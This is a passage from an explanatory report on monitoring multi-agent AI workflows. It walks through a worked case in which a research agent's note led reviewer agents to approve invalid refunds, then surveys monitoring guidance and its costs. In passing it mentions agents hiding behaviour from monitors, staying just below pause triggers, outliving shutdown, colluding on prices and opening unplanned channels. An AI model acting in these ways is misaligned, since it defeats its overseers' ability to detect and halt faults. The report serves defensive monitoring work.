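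Ma and colleagues' AI auditor found every failure planted in their simulations, but nobody knows how many problems it missed in the traces from other frameworks.

Reid and colleagues propose multiplying a failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the factor is five, the team plans for a 10% failure rate in real use. The factor should be larger when the simulation is a less reliable guide, but the paper gives no way to calculate it, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the team's judgement.

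A better check uses secret faults designed by someone who has not seen the monitors. Reid and colleagues recommend that people who test a system by attacking it work independently of its developers or be rewarded for finding problems, because developers are under pressure to meet deadlines. Testing with secret faults would show the shop how well its monitors detect faults its staff did not expect.

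### From an alert to a decision

Customers request refunds on 1,000 orders each day, about 200 of them delivered by Carrier B. The shop normally refuses 40 of the Carrier B requests. On Tuesday it refuses 14, which is 4.6 standard deviations below normal and triggers an alert. Total refusals, at 174, are only 2.1 standard deviations below normal, so the chart of all refusals does not trigger one.

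The staff first check the log and the software versions, because that takes minutes and could end the investigation. The log has a result for each of the 1,000 requests, and the payments match the bank's statement. All the agents still use the same model and prompts as in the baseline.

Next they check the mix of requests. Carrier B's cases are usually half damaged items, with a refusal rate of 10%, and half changed minds, with a refusal rate of 30%. On Tuesday there were 110 damaged items and 90 changed minds, so the expected number of refusals was 11 + 27 = 38, rather than the 40 an even split would give. The mix therefore explains two of the 26 missing refusals.

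They then look for the agents and links involved. Eleven reviewers refused none of their 110 carrier B cases, although about 21 refusals would be normal. The other nine refused 14 of 90, close to the expected 17. The 11 reviewers had exchanged no messages, but according to the record of shared files, all of them and none of the other nine had read the research agent's remark that carrier B's files lack delivery dates.

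This is not yet proof, but money is leaving the shop, so the staff immediately send any carrier B case that has no delivery date to human employees. That adds about 50 cases a day to the 100 the employees already handle, which they can manage for a few days.

The staff now read 20 randomly chosen traces of paid carrier B cases, ten from each group of reviewers. They need both groups because an odd step might be just as common among reviewers that behave normally. In eight of the ten traces from reviewers that had read the remark, the reviewer accepted a missing delivery date and cited the remark. In three of those eight, the delivery database contained the date, which showed that the customer had no valid claim. The traces from the other group contain nothing similar.

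To test whether the remark was the cause, copies of the agents replay Tuesday's 200 carrier B cases four times with the remark and four times with an unrelated remark of the same length. They refuse 11 to 17 cases per replay with the original remark and 34 to 43 with the unrelated one. If the choice of remark made no difference, there would be no overlap between the two sets of counts only 3% of the time.

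The staff have three ways to respond. If the cause is unclear, they can gain time by slowing the agents, for example by limiting returns or sending more cases to people. Once they know which agent or link is responsible, they can isolate it. If the harm is serious and spreading faster than they can trace it, they should stop the whole workflow. In this case they isolate the source by deleting the remark and making the notes read-only until they have checked later versions and the reviewers' memories for reworded copies. The other 800 requests a day continue as usual. The fault caused about 24 wrong payments of $40 on Tuesday, a total of just under $1,000.

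Before deleting anything, the staff save the notes and the agents' memories, which they need to repeat the replays. A command to stop the workflow has to reach every agent. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues warn that an agent can keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started it. They also recommend keeping monitors' scores out of any training, because agents rewarded for avoiding alarms may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

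Some alerts, such as those for duplicate payments or an unplanned channel between agents, call for action before any analysis. OpenAI's staff noticed such a channel before the Hugging Face break-in. The shop should decide in advance which alerts require an immediate halt and who may order one at night.

### Official and industry guidance

The Gradient Institute in Australia prepared both reports by Reid and colleagues, with support from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The reports share four authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, covers similar material in *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*.

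| Guidance | Scope | Main recommendations for monitoring | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Agents within one organisation | Repeat simulations, test in stages, and compare results with single agents, human teams and past performance | Research and invented examples |
| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | One organisation, several with shared rules, and open networks | Log the whole chain of actions, map interactions, insert faults, limit reviewers' workload, and let them stop agents | Research and some public incidents |
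| AWS | Customers that run agents on its services | Collect baselines, raise alerts on deviations and new routes, search logs on a schedule, and write a response plan | No test results |

None of the three is binding. The 2025 report calls itself a toolkit, and the 2026 report makes no policy recommendations, though it notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logging the chain of actions.

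AWS gives the most specific list of measures: message rates, how often workflows run, response times, errors for each pair of agents, and changes in the interaction graph. It warns that turning on anomaly detection before collecting a baseline will lead to either too many false alarms or too many missed problems. But it does not say how long the baseline should be or how wide to set the limits, and the tools it recommends are its own.

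Those five measures could easily have missed the carrier B problem, because the reviewers worked at their usual speed, reported no errors and sent messages along the usual routes. AWS also suggests scoring agents' answers for correctness, which might have caught it. None of AWS's coordination measures compares agents' outputs with each other, so a team that relied on them alone could miss convergence. To detect convergence, the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues suggests measures of similarity, entropy and disagreement.

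The two Australian reports mainly provide evidence of how agents fail, with little on how reliably monitors detect the failures. According to the 2025 report, there is little data on failures in real use, and companies will probably keep them quiet to protect their reputations. The guidance is a reasonable list of things to record and test, but a team still has to measure false alarms and detection delays on its own system.

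### When nobody holds all the logs

The shop could solve the carrier B case because it had every relevant record. Suppose instead that its research agent asks the carrier's agent about a parcel, the carrier's agent asks a warehouse company's agent, and that agent asks the shop for the order details under a new case number. If every 100 questions lead to 110 more on the next round, the shop sees only a growing number of questions from the warehouse company that seem unrelated. A run identifier that all three companies passed on would reveal the loop.

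For organisations that agree on common rules, Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities for agents and a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each organisation would sign the records of its own agents. A signature shows that the organisation vouches for a record, but does not prove that the record is true. Organisations can also interpret the same record differently. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent reads the delivery date 03-07-2026 as 7 March and the supplier's agent reads it as 3 July.

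Organisations may not want to share their logs. Sellers profit at their customers' expense when their agents keep prices high, so they have little reason to hand over the logs that would be most useful. A marketplace operator can still watch for prices that rise together and pause trading when they do. Reid and colleagues advise operators to keep the exact triggers for automatic pauses secret, so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them.

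Sharing patterns may be more acceptable than sharing messages. In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection without sharing customer data. A similar arrangement might let companies compare message rates or error rates, though fraud is a clearer target for detection than emergent behaviour.

On the open internet, no operator sits between the agents, so nobody can monitor them all. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms either, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. The shop can still limit how fast its own agents act, treat messages from unknown agents as untrusted, and monitor its own outcomes without anyone else's logs.

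### What monitoring costs

Storage is the smallest cost for a company the size of the shop. If each step takes 20 kilobytes with its full text, the shop's 7,500 steps a day produce about 55 gigabytes of logs a year, which would fit on a phone.

Monitoring that requires extra model use takes more computing. Asking 20 reviewers 50 probe questions 20 times each produces 20,000 answers. If this is done monthly, it equals about 9% of the number of steps in the agents' ordinary work. Replays can take far more computing. Testing for a moderate effect may require replaying a full week 34 times, which uses as much computing as 34 weeks of normal operation. The eight replays of carrier B's cases used only as much as 1.6 days of normal operation, so locating a problem before testing its cause can greatly reduce the computing needed.

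Staff time depends mostly on the alarm limits. If each alert takes two hours to investigate, 1.3 false alarms a day take 78 hours a month, about half of one person's working time, while one false alarm a month takes two hours. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents when the queue exceeds the cap, because people who approve too many cases start to approve them automatically.

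The logs also contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and monitoring gives more people and programs access to them. If the shop uses a language model to summarise traces, the summaries may reveal private information. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models leaked such information in roughly 40% of meeting-summary tasks, despite prompts telling them to protect it. The shop can replace names and addresses with codes before it stores a message, and keep the key in a separate system. Investigators can then still follow one customer's case through the workflow. A detailed complaint may still identify its author, so the shop also has to restrict who can read the full text.
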